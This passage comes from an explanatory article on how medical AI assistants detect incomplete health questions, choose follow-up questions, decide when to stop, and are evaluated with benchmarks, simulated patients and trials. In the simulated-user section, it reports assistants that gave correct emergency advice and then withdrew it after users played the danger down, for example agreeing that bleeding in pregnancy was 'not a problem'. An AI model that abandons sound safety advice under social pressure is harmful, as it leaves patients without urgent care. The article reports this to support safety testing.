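φₖ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × I(Y; Cₖ | x, C_A),

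where A is a set of phrases that the system has already settled and the sum runs over every such set that leaves out k. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those phrases come before k. The second factor is the information that settling phrase k then adds about the answer Y. A simpler method would measure each phrase only when all the others are settled, but in this example it would give each phrase 0.5 bits, which adds up to more uncertainty than there was.

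Lee and colleagues used three readings per phrase and five answers per combination of readings, so a question with three ambiguous phrases takes 135 answers.

They tested detection on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs in which an ambiguity can change whether one sentence follows from the other. These are the AUROCs for separating ambiguous inputs from clear ones:

| Test set and model | Input clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
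| --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA, GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| AmbiEnt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.76 |

ShaQ has a large lead on AmbiEnt, where the wording is ambiguous. The two methods perform similarly on AmbigQA, where questions often lack a detail such as a date or a country. Incomplete health questions are more like those in AmbigQA, so a builder can expect the smaller benefit from ShaQ.

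In an editing test by Lee and colleagues, a language model played a user who rewrote ambiguous trivia questions after seeing each method's feedback. With ShaQ's feedback, it changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell by 0.039 from about 0.375. With a semantic entropy score, it changed 6.5 words and the entropy fell by 0.033. With a score from input clarification ensembling, it changed 6.8 words and the entropy rose by 0.063. ShaQ did best, but its advantage over semantic entropy was about one word per question, and the averages imply that the test had only 33 questions. They did not measure whether the rewritten question matched what a real user would have meant, and a rewrite that invents a detail can lower entropy too.

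The medical evidence consists of examples from MediTOD, a collection of 213 staged interviews in which medical professionals played both doctor and patient. In one, ShaQ marked the words "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm. The phrase could mean pus or blood, and the doctor next asked about blood. The examples are sensible, but Lee and colleagues do not report how often the method marked harmless phrases or missed important ones.

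A missing fact may not correspond to any phrase in the question. In the ibuprofen question, ShaQ could mark "I" and write "a pregnant woman" as one reading, or it could mark only "pain" and leave out pregnancy. It is therefore better to start from a list of facts that could change the answer than from a list of phrases. A phrase's Shapley value also doesn't measure how useful it would be to ask about that phrase first. In the painkiller example, the first question removes 0.31 bits, not 0.41, because the system asks it while the other phrase is still unsettled.

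### Information gain and expected harm

*Expected information gain* is the average fall in entropy that a question would bring. If q is the question and a is the user's reply, then

gain(q) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, a)].

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the usual strategy, which is to ask the question with the highest gain, update the probabilities and repeat. Y can be the diagnosis or the advice, but advice is usually the better choice for a medical assistant because two diagnoses may need the same treatment.

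The alternative is to measure how much harm a question would prevent, which decision theorists call the *value of information*. The system finds the lowest expected cost it could achieve by answering now, and subtracts the lowest expected cost it could achieve after the reply:

value(q) = min E[cost of advice] − E[min E[cost of advice | a]].

Each minimum is over the advice the assistant could give. As in *CATWAY*'s rule for robots, the question is worth asking only if this value exceeds the burden of asking it.

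These two measures can disagree. Suppose a user asks whether they can take a drug, and there is a 2% chance that they take another medicine that interacts with it dangerously. On a single scale, a wrong yes does 100 units of harm, telling the user to avoid the drug needlessly does 10, and the burden of answering a question is 0.5. Without asking, the best advice is yes, with an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Asking about other medicines reduces this to 0 if the user answers correctly. The question is worth asking because that reduction of 2 exceeds the burden of 0.5, even though the answer resolves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty.

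Suppose the assistant recommends one cream to people under 40 and another to older people, but both creams work equally well at any age. If half of its users are under 40, asking for the user's age removes one bit of uncertainty about which cream it will recommend, but doesn't prevent any harm. This is *over-asking*, which means asking for information that wouldn't change the advice in any way that matters.

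| Question | Information gain | Expected harm prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you take any other medicines? | 0.14 bits | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| How old are you? | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A system that ranked questions by information gain would ask for the age first. Information gain is still useful when the harms from different mistakes are similar or unknown, but a system that advises on medicines can usually do better with even a rough estimate of harm.

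Choosing one question at a time can also fail. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* notes that a question with little immediate gain is sometimes needed to make a later one useful. This also applies when questions are valued by the harm they prevent. Ibuprofen is especially risky for the kidneys in people who take both a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure medicine. Suppose that 10% of users take each drug, independently, so 1% take both. Suppose also that only the combination causes harm, with a loss of 100, and that needlessly advising against ibuprofen has a loss of 15. Approving ibuprofen without asking anything then has an expected loss of 1. If a user reports taking a diuretic, the expected loss is 10 for approving ibuprofen and 13.5 for advising against it. The advice stays the same, so asking only about the diuretic is worth nothing.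 Asking about the ACE inhibitor too, but only when the user takes a diuretic, prevents the whole expected loss of 1, while the questions themselves add an average loss of 0.55. A system should therefore judge short sequences of questions as well as single ones.

Both measures depend on predicting how users will reply, so the diagnostic system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) does not calculate information gain. As an approximation, it chooses questions by how well they cover a fixed set of topics. If the builder takes the possible missing facts from a drug's label, clinicians can estimate how common and how harmful each one is.

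The form of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a trade-off between the user's effort and how well the system predicts what the user wants. In some conditions of their non-medical experiments with 388 people, GPT-4 asked either yes-or-no or open-ended questions. They describe yes-or-no questions as easy to answer, and open-ended ones as harder but able to elicit more. A medical assistant could ask "Do you take warfarin?", which is easy to answer but covers only one drug, or "What medicines do you take?", which may bring up one that the system had not considered.

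### What happens when models may ask

The benchmark *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find missing facts by asking for them. It converts exam questions and 140 dermatology cases into conversations. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a multiple-choice question. It can then either choose an answer or put questions to a simulated patient, which replies with facts from the full record.

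GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of the exam questions correctly with the full record and 45.6% with only the starting facts. When it could ask for more information, its accuracy fell to 42.2%. Each tested model asked no questions in most of the cases.

Part of the problem was that the model had trouble using the replies. Many of its questions had no answer in the record, and it often repeated them. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above the model's accuracy without asking questions. A medical assistant could similarly keep a short summary of the known facts and answer from that.

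The best version separated the decision to ask from the choice of question. Before each turn, the model gave reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale three times, then asked another question if the average rating was below a cut-off. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 50.2%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to the missing facts. Writing out reasons mostly helped the model ask better questions and had little effect on when it asked them.

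Current models ask questions far more readily than these older ones when a task invites it. But reasoning well and asking good questions still seem to be separate skills. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites a newer benchmark, EviMed, as showing that strong reasoning does not guarantee that a model will collect information effectively.

### Systems that plan their questions

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to choose questions for diagnosis. The system lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each, then writes questions that could rule out the leading diagnosis or support a less likely one, plus one that explores something new. It asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities and repeats the process until it reaches a threshold.

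Related diagnoses add less to the system's entropy than unrelated ones, so it avoids some unnecessary questions, such as those that only tell apart two subtypes of pneumonia. But related diseases can need very different treatment. For example, bacterial meningitis needs antibiotics immediately, while most viral meningitis doesn't need them.

The test of MedClarify used 469 cases and Llama 3.3 70B. With most of the clinical information hidden, MedClarify's first-choice diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a single guess made without asking questions. It was right 5.7 points more often than the same model choosing its own questions, and it asked fewer questions per case (8.96 instead of 9.81). So about four fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and the rest came from how MedClarify chose them.

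For a home assistant, it matters which kind of information is missing. Hiding laboratory results lowered the model's accuracy by 19.8 points, hiding scans by 16.6, and hiding symptoms by only 7.2. A simulated patient can supply a blood test from the case file, but most people at home can't.

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. The network represents how risk factors affect the chance of each disease and how often each disease causes each symptom. A language model builds the network from a small set of clinical notes and medical reference pages, and also estimates its probabilities. During an interview, the network updates the diagnoses after each reply, and a language model uses them to choose the next question.

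In one example, a patient had been coughing for three weeks and had begun to cough up blood. The network gave tuberculosis a probability of 89%, and the system asked about chills or fever. Llama 3 8B alone asked about a headache. In simulated interviews, the full system outperformed language models used alone or with document retrieval, and the gains were largest for small models. The network's probabilities are a language model's estimates, though a clinician can inspect and correct them.

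Other researchers train the model to ask better questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* rewards a model for the information its questions gain, so that it learns to choose well without calculating the gain each time. The skill transferred to unfamiliar subjects. *ALFA* (2025) trains a model on comparisons between questions, judged on qualities such as clarity, relevance to the diagnosis and whether a patient could answer them. Its test used MediQ and changed only the part of the system that writes questions, keeping the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer the same. Developers can use the same design to find which part of a system is causing its errors.

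### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The strongest published results come from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system described in *Science* in October 2026. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, starts each test case with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, replies from the full case report. If the report doesn't contain a requested result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one, because a refusal could reveal which tests the original doctors ordered. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the benchmark adds up the cost of the tests.

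MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. As DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains, one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses. Another picks up to three tests per round, favouring those that would help distinguish between the diagnoses. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth can veto expensive tests that would add little information, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

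In one case, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for individual physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not. On more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money was 81% accurate on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

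These results show that current models can plan a long investigation and weigh the cost of each step. They are less informative about a chatbot for the public, which can't order blood tests and has to rely on what users know and remember. The benchmark also measures accuracy and money but not harm, so a system would get the same score whether it ruled out the most dangerous diagnosis first or last.

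### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. This limits the length of the interview, but the number doesn't depend on what the user has said. In MediQ, accuracy fell when a fixed rule made the conversation too long.

Confidence rules adapt the number of questions to the case. Raising the confidence cut-off in MediQ led to more questions and better answers. However, such a rule can stop too soon when the remaining risk is unlikely but serious. In the drug interaction example, the assistant is 98% sure the answer is yes before it asks anything, so a rule that stops at 95% would prevent it from asking about other medicines.

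Under a rule based on harm, the assistant keeps asking as long as some question, or short sequence of questions, would prevent enough expected harm to outweigh the burden of asking. Suppose four possible contraindications carry expected harms of 2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and each question adds a burden of 0.5 on the same scale. The assistant should ask about the first two and stop, for a net benefit of 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. Asking about all four in one message would be better if the total burden were 1, because the net benefit would be 3.2 − 1 = 2.2. The list has to be short, because people may skim a long one and reply "no" to all of it.

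Each further question probably tries the user's patience more, so the assistant should ask the most valuable one first. It can include the smaller risks it didn't ask about as exceptions in its answer, such as "unless you have asthma that ibuprofen makes worse".

When the model lacks medical knowledge, the system should stop asking questions and search for that knowledge. *KnowGuard* (2025) describes a system that searches a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts, before it abstains.

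### When the user doesn't know

A system can easily wrongly record "I don't know" as "no". In Saley and colleagues' standard test, the simulated patient says no to anything the clinical note doesn't mention. They also use a noisier, more realistic patient who is sometimes unsure.

Their network estimates that 76.5% of people with tuberculosis have a fever. If a patient denies having one, the odds of tuberculosis relative to a disease that doesn't cause fever fall to 23.5% of their previous value. If the patient isn't sure because they haven't taken their temperature, the network should leave fever out of the calculation, and the odds should stay the same. Recording "not sure" as "no" would cut the odds to about a quarter of what they should be.

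An assistant should record each fact as yes, no or unknown. If the user says "I don't know", it can ask one easier question. Someone who can't name their tablets may know what they are for, or may be able to read the name on the box. If that fails, repeating the question will only frustrate the user, as the repeated questions in MediQ suggest.

The assistant then has to choose its advice without knowing the fact. It may also need to change its estimate of the chance of an interaction. A person who doesn't know what their tablets are is at least taking some, so the chance might be 10% instead of 2%. If the harm from an interaction is scored at 100, the expected loss from answering yes is now 10. Suggesting a painkiller that is safe with or without the interaction, or a quick call to a pharmacist, will probably have a lower expected loss.

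### Facts in the patient's records

If the user has connected their medical records, the assistant should look there before asking. The records can supply an exact drug name, a dose or a kidney test result that the user doesn't remember. But the user may be taking medicines that aren't in the records, since people buy medicines without a prescription and see doctors in more than one place.

Whether to ask anyway depends on how complete the record is. Suppose again that 2% of users take an interacting medicine, and that the records would show it 90% of the time. If a user's record doesn't show one, the remaining probability is

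0.002 / (0.002 + 0.98) = 0.2%.

The expected harm is then 0.2, which is less than the burden of asking, set at 0.5. If the records would show the medicine only 60% of the time, the remaining probability is 0.8% and the expected harm is 0.8, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant should also check old record entries with the user. A question such as "Your record from last year lists warfarin. Do you still take it?" is easier to answer than an open question about medicines, and it shows the user where the assistant got the information. Facts that change quickly, such as pregnancy or a new symptom, are usually worth asking about even when the record is good.

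### Warning signs

One case in *MedClarify* is a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. MedClarify and the comparison system each asked ten questions. The comparison system diagnosed a heart problem, while MedClarify correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas. But if the man were typing at home, ten questions from either system would have delayed the advice he needed, which was to call an ambulance.

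The value of information explains why urgent advice should come first here, as it should for the user with black stools. A heart attack, a torn aorta and acute pancreatitis all need emergency care, so the first piece of advice is to get it. Asking questions first, such as where the pain spreads, would delay that advice without changing it.

Clinicians should draw up the list of warning signs that trigger this advice, such as severe chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness on one side of the body, and thoughts of suicide. The system has to check both the user's first message and later replies against the list, because a user may mention a warning sign only when answering a question about something else. After giving the urgent advice, the system can ask about things that affect what to do until help arrives, such as whether the person is alone.

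Often the first message is worrying but not conclusive. Most headaches are harmless, but one that reaches its worst within a minute can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. If someone mentions only a bad headache, the assistant should ask how quickly it came on before asking about anything less serious. That question may provide little information on average, since nearly everyone will describe a gradual start, but a sudden start would change the advice from taking a painkiller to calling an ambulance.

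## Testing the whole assistant

An assistant can detect that a question is incomplete, ask about the right fact and still give bad advice, because the user may misunderstand the follow-up question or the assistant may misuse the reply. Developers therefore have to test the whole conversation to find out whether asking makes the advice safer.

Liu and colleagues took a first step towards such a test. They gave four models the ambiguous versions of CV-MedBench's exam questions and measured how often each model chose the right option. They replaced any question that the probe scored above 0.5 with the complete original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. The table shows each model's accuracy with and without these replacements.

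| Model | MedQA questions | MedMCQA questions | MedExQA questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6% → 59.4% | 50.5% → 56.6% | 64.2% → 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% → 57.2% | 48.1% → 54.1% | 60.7% → 68.3% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 60.8% → 76.4% | 56.4% → 73.9% | 59.3% → 69.6% |
| BioMistral-7B | 36.4% → 41.2% | 36.2% → 41.4% | 46.0% → 57.9% |

The gains range from 4.79 to 17.50 percentage points and average 9.48. Using the model's own ratings of question clarity to choose which questions to replace gave an average gain of 3.7 points.

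### What the accuracy gain leaves out

Every question in this experiment was ambiguous, so a system could do well without a probe by asking for clarification every time. Its accuracy would then be the model's accuracy on the original questions. Liu and colleagues did not include this strategy in their comparison. Since the probe detects most of the rewrites, its results are probably close to what always asking would achieve.

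The probe may also have beaten the clarity rating only because it flagged more questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, the clarity rating gained 3.1 points and the probe gained 10.8. If the probe flagged nearly every question, flagging 29% of them at random would have gained about as much as the clarity rating did.

This experiment had no clear inputs, so no method could lose anything by asking needlessly. The results therefore don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the probe helps by "avoiding unnecessary interventions on clear inputs". The gain would also be smaller in a realistic mix of questions. If 10% of users' questions were incomplete, a gain of 10.8 points on those would raise overall accuracy by about 1.1 points.

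The simulated user was unusually well informed, too. In the printed example about burning on urination, the replacement restores measurements and examination findings that few people at home would know. It also restores the exam's wording, which may be easier for a model that has trained on similar questions.

The answer key accepts only the original answer. If a rewrite omits that a woman is pregnant, an antibiotic that suits most women with her symptoms would still count as wrong, although it would be right for many people who might send that message. Clarification therefore raises accuracy partly by telling the model which patient the key's answer is for. The prompt also made the model choose one of four options, so the model could not give a separate answer for each case.

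Qwen2.5-7B got 51% of the MedQA questions wrong without the replacements and 41% with them. About four fifths of its errors remained, so missing facts were the lesser problem for a model this small.

### HealthBench and physicians' ratings

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to ordinary use because the model writes a reply instead of choosing an option. *Introducing HealthBench* describes a set of 5,000 conversations built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. A grading model checks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Some criteria reward seeking missing context, so a clarifying question can earn points.

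The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports scores from the benchmark's 2025 launch: 0.60 for OpenAI's o3, 0.54 for xAI's Grok 3, and 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. These totals combine context-seeking with accuracy, completeness and communication, so a model can improve its total while still asking for missing information too rarely. Looking at the context-seeking results separately would help a builder spot this.

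OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared physicians' replies to typical health conversations with replies from several models. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians judged the replies, reviewing 3,500 in all. GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, was less likely to fail to seek needed context than the older models and the physicians were. It also missed fewer warning signs. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models at the time on a group of health evaluations that includes a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional.

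This is good evidence of progress between models, although OpenAI ran the evaluation itself. It is weaker evidence about doctors because they don't normally write chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched HealthBench. A doctor who would ask several quick questions in a consultation might write one long answer instead.

HealthBench also grades only one reply per conversation, so a model can earn credit for asking a question without having to use the answer. GPT-3.5 had trouble using the answers it received in MediQ.

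### Triage tests that forbid questions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it often underestimated emergencies. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and tested each in 16 variants. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

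The assistant recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care in 33 of its 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to cases that needed only home care, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it doesn't estimate how often the tool misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool never underestimated the emergency.

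Half of the study's descriptions included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the other half gave only symptoms and history. The tool's accuracy was 78% with measurements and 55% without them. Most of the extra errors were overly cautious. Among cases that needed only home care, the tool chose too high a level of care 34% of the time with measurements and 95% without.

A doctor with so little information would ask for more, but the prompt forbade clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. The table shows how often the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions.

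| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Emergencies underestimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | One of four levels | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One of four levels | 21% |

The 50% understates how careful the free-text replies were. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The language models that graded the replies counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician reviewed a sample of 23 replies and considered 20 safe.

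Of the 720 free-text replies to the patient-style messages, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. At least 37% contained a direct question, from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. These percentages come from keyword searches, so they are approximate.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues weaken the case that these models dismiss emergencies, but they don't show that patients would be safe. That depends on whether the patient checks their ketones and what the model advises next, but the test stopped after one reply. The researchers recommend a longer test in which the patient's answers are fixed in advance, so that the model can ask questions and every model gets the same facts.

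### Simulated patients

A fixed script can't cover every question a model might ask, so many researchers have a language model play the patient. This lets them run thousands of conversations easily, but the simulated patient may be too helpful.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in general chatbot conversations. The simulated users disclosed more about themselves, gave more positive feedback and were more easily satisfied. They also rarely created difficulties such as missing context. This could make them nearly worthless for testing whether an assistant detects missing facts, because a simulated patient may mention a pregnancy before the assistant can ask about it.

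Simulated patients can also have the opposite fault of inventing facts. *VeriSim* (2026) provides a questionnaire that both human reviewers and a language model can use to check for this. It covers whether the patient mentioned a symptom that isn't in the case, made a medically impossible claim or revealed information only a doctor would have. It also includes a rating of how well the patient's openness matched the behaviour the researchers assigned. A builder should discard conversations that fail any of the first three checks, because the correct answer for the case may not fit what the patient told the assistant.

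Simulations are more useful when the simulated users are difficult in the ways real users are. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test three health assistants on WhatsApp. One screened people for a breathing programme in India, another supported hearing health in South Africa, and the third coached women with diabetes in Kenya. Local experts compared the simulated users with real conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulated users representative.

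Some of the simulated users knew their long-term medicines only by colour and shape. Others wrote Hindi in Latin letters or used "jee-ghabrana", which literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell. The assistant can't resolve that ambiguity unless it recognises both meanings, and a test in standard English would never include the phrase.

In more than 5,000 turns of conversation, the most important failure was that assistants gave correct emergency advice, then withdrew it when the user played down the emergency without adding any medical facts. One agreed with a pregnant user that vaginal bleeding was "not a problem" because it had followed sex. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning. This happened with both MedGemma, an open medical model, and the general models, ChatGPT and Claude.

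This is a particular risk for an assistant that asks questions, because each extra turn gives a frightened or busy user another chance to pressure it into withdrawing good advice. The researchers instructed the simulated users to push back, so the study shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often real users cause it. UserTrace, the company that developed the simulation tool, led the study.

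### Trials with real people

A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues gives the clearest warning about tests that don't involve people. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios that doctors had written, then decided what was wrong and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used other sources, mostly search engines. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

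When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people using the same models identified it less than 35% of the time, while those using search engines did so more than 40% of the time. The models alone chose the right action in about 56% of cases, and people using them did so in about 44%, which was no better than the control group.

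Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed, and they tended to give information a little at a time. Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

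The second phrase leaves out how suddenly the headache began, which is the first thing the assistant should have asked about. The two phrases also describe different levels of severity, so we can't be sure which difference changed the advice.

Better questions would have fixed only part of the problem, because an assistant can collect every relevant fact and still fail if its advice is hard to follow. Participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Many replies also mixed good and bad advice, and participants couldn't tell which was which.

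The trial's models date from 2024, and newer ones seek context more often. Its participants were also acting out a scenario from a doctor's description, so they could in principle have supplied every detail. A real patient has to work out which sensations are worth mentioning, but also has more reason to answer carefully.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers had 130 people bring their own health questions to two assistants, ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to seek context. The ordinary version asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, while the trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 88%. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the trained version and 3.3 with the ordinary one.

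Participants found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which version to use next time. The study measured their opinions, not whether the advice was right. The trained version also displayed its questions in a separate column, so the layout may explain some of the difference.

How the assistant lays out its questions seems to affect whether people answer them. In an earlier round, it put its questions inside long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". A benchmark that gives credit for any reply containing a question would not have detected this problem.

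Research with patients in clinics is at an early stage. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons they had set in advance, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The physicians made corrections or additions in up to six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history.

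*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of underestimated urgency between 2% and 17.2%. Some of that range probably reflects different definitions, since the study with the lowest rate counted only errors that could cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. In one study, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may not have needed one, but a test that records only the tool's advice can't show whether people follow it.

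### A test protocol

A builder can start with a random sample of questions from the service's own users. Two clinicians should label them, as in the test of a probe on real patient questions. Their labels give the rate of incomplete questions, which is needed for the rest of the test.

If incomplete questions are rare, the test can include extra ones and weight the results afterwards. Suppose an assistant asks for more information needlessly on 8% of 300 complete questions and answers 12% of 300 incomplete ones without asking. If 10% of real questions are incomplete, then of every 1,000 real questions, it would ask needlessly on 72 and answer 12 incomplete ones without asking.

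For each incomplete question, clinicians should describe at least two patients who might type the same words but need different advice, so that the answer key doesn't depend on a single reading of the question. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" could come from a healthy 30-year-old or from someone who is 34 weeks pregnant. An unconditional yes is wrong for the pregnant patient. A reply that covers both cases can count as right for each patient.

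Each patient needs a fact sheet that lists what they would say unprompted, what they would say only if asked, and what they don't know. If a language model plays the patient, it should take its facts only from this sheet. The assistant then gets the facts it asks for, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment the assistant got the whole exam question.

The next step is to run several versions of the assistant with the same underlying model and the same patients:

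- one that never asks
- one that always asks before answering
- one whose prompt tells it to ask when it needs more information
- one that uses the probe or other score to decide

All the versions that ask questions should word them the same way. Otherwise, gains from better wording may be wrongly attributed to the score. The prompted version is now a strong baseline, even though *Towards Better Health Conversations* cites earlier work in which telling models to ask made them less accurate.

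| Measure | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers | Final advice that could seriously harm the patient on the fact sheet |
| Needless questions | Questions to which no plausible reply would change the advice |
| Turns | Messages the user sends before getting advice they can act on |
| Abandonment | Users who leave after a question and before getting advice |
| Missed emergencies | Emergencies in which the assistant doesn't promptly advise urgent care, or later withdraws that advice |
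| Needless referrals | Patients sent to a clinician who could safely have managed at home |

Clinicians should judge the advice without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it. A language model can grade most of the conversations if clinicians check a sample, especially of those with conditional advice. The graders in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study found conditional advice hard to classify.

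The next table shows why the comparison needs all four versions. It assumes that 100 of 1,000 users send incomplete questions and that 10% of users leave when the assistant asks them a question. The third row uses GPT-5.5's results when researchers asked it directly whether health queries lacked information about the patient. The fourth row uses the hypothetical detector from the earlier example about thresholds, which catches 95% of incomplete questions and wrongly flags 10% of complete ones.

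| Rule | Incomplete questions answered without asking | Needless questions | Users who leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Ask if GPT-5.5 labels the question incomplete | 12 | 104 | 19 |
| Ask if the detector flags the question | 5 | 90 | 19 |

The detector looks excellent compared with never asking, but its benefit over a simple prompt is much smaller. Per 1,000 users, it catches seven more incomplete questions than the prompt does and asks 14 fewer needless follow-up questions. That may still be worth having if the missed questions are dangerous. Detecting such a small benefit also takes a fairly large test. With 100 incomplete questions, the difference between catching 88% and 95% of them could easily be chance, while with 300 it probably wouldn't be.

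Emergencies need their own test set because they are rare in ordinary traffic. If the assistant handles 300 emergencies without missing any, the builder can be reasonably confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases. The set should include less obvious emergencies as well as classic ones, because ChatGPT Health handled asthma and stroke so differently. In some cases, the patient should mention the warning sign only in a later message. In others, the patient should play the sign down without adding new facts, to test whether the assistant changes its advice only when the facts change.

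An average can hide a failure in one group of patients, so the builder should report results separately by age, sex, pregnancy, ethnic group and language. Each group needs enough cases, because even sixty emergencies in one language with no misses would rule out only miss rates above about 5%. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients, but their results were compatible with a rate of underestimated cases anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher among Black patients. Messages in each language should come from people who speak it, with their usual spelling and local names for medicines, because a translation of a tidy English question will probably be tidy too.

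Only data from real users can show how many people give up before finishing a conversation, and even large usage records may leave those people out. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions with an online symptom checker and records how many questions each user answered, but it includes only completed sessions. A builder should also record unfinished conversations, including the last question before each user left.

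Before launch, members of the public should try the versions using written scenarios, as in Bean's trial, and then a small group of patients should use the assistant while clinicians watch. If the assistant passes, the builder can randomly assign real users to the prompted version or the one with the score, with the same emergency safeguards in both. A few days later, the builder can send users a short message to ask what they did and whether they needed urgent care. People who don't reply may differ from those who do, so the builder should report the response rate for each version. The scripted tests are easy enough to repeat whenever the underlying model, the prompt or the threshold changes.
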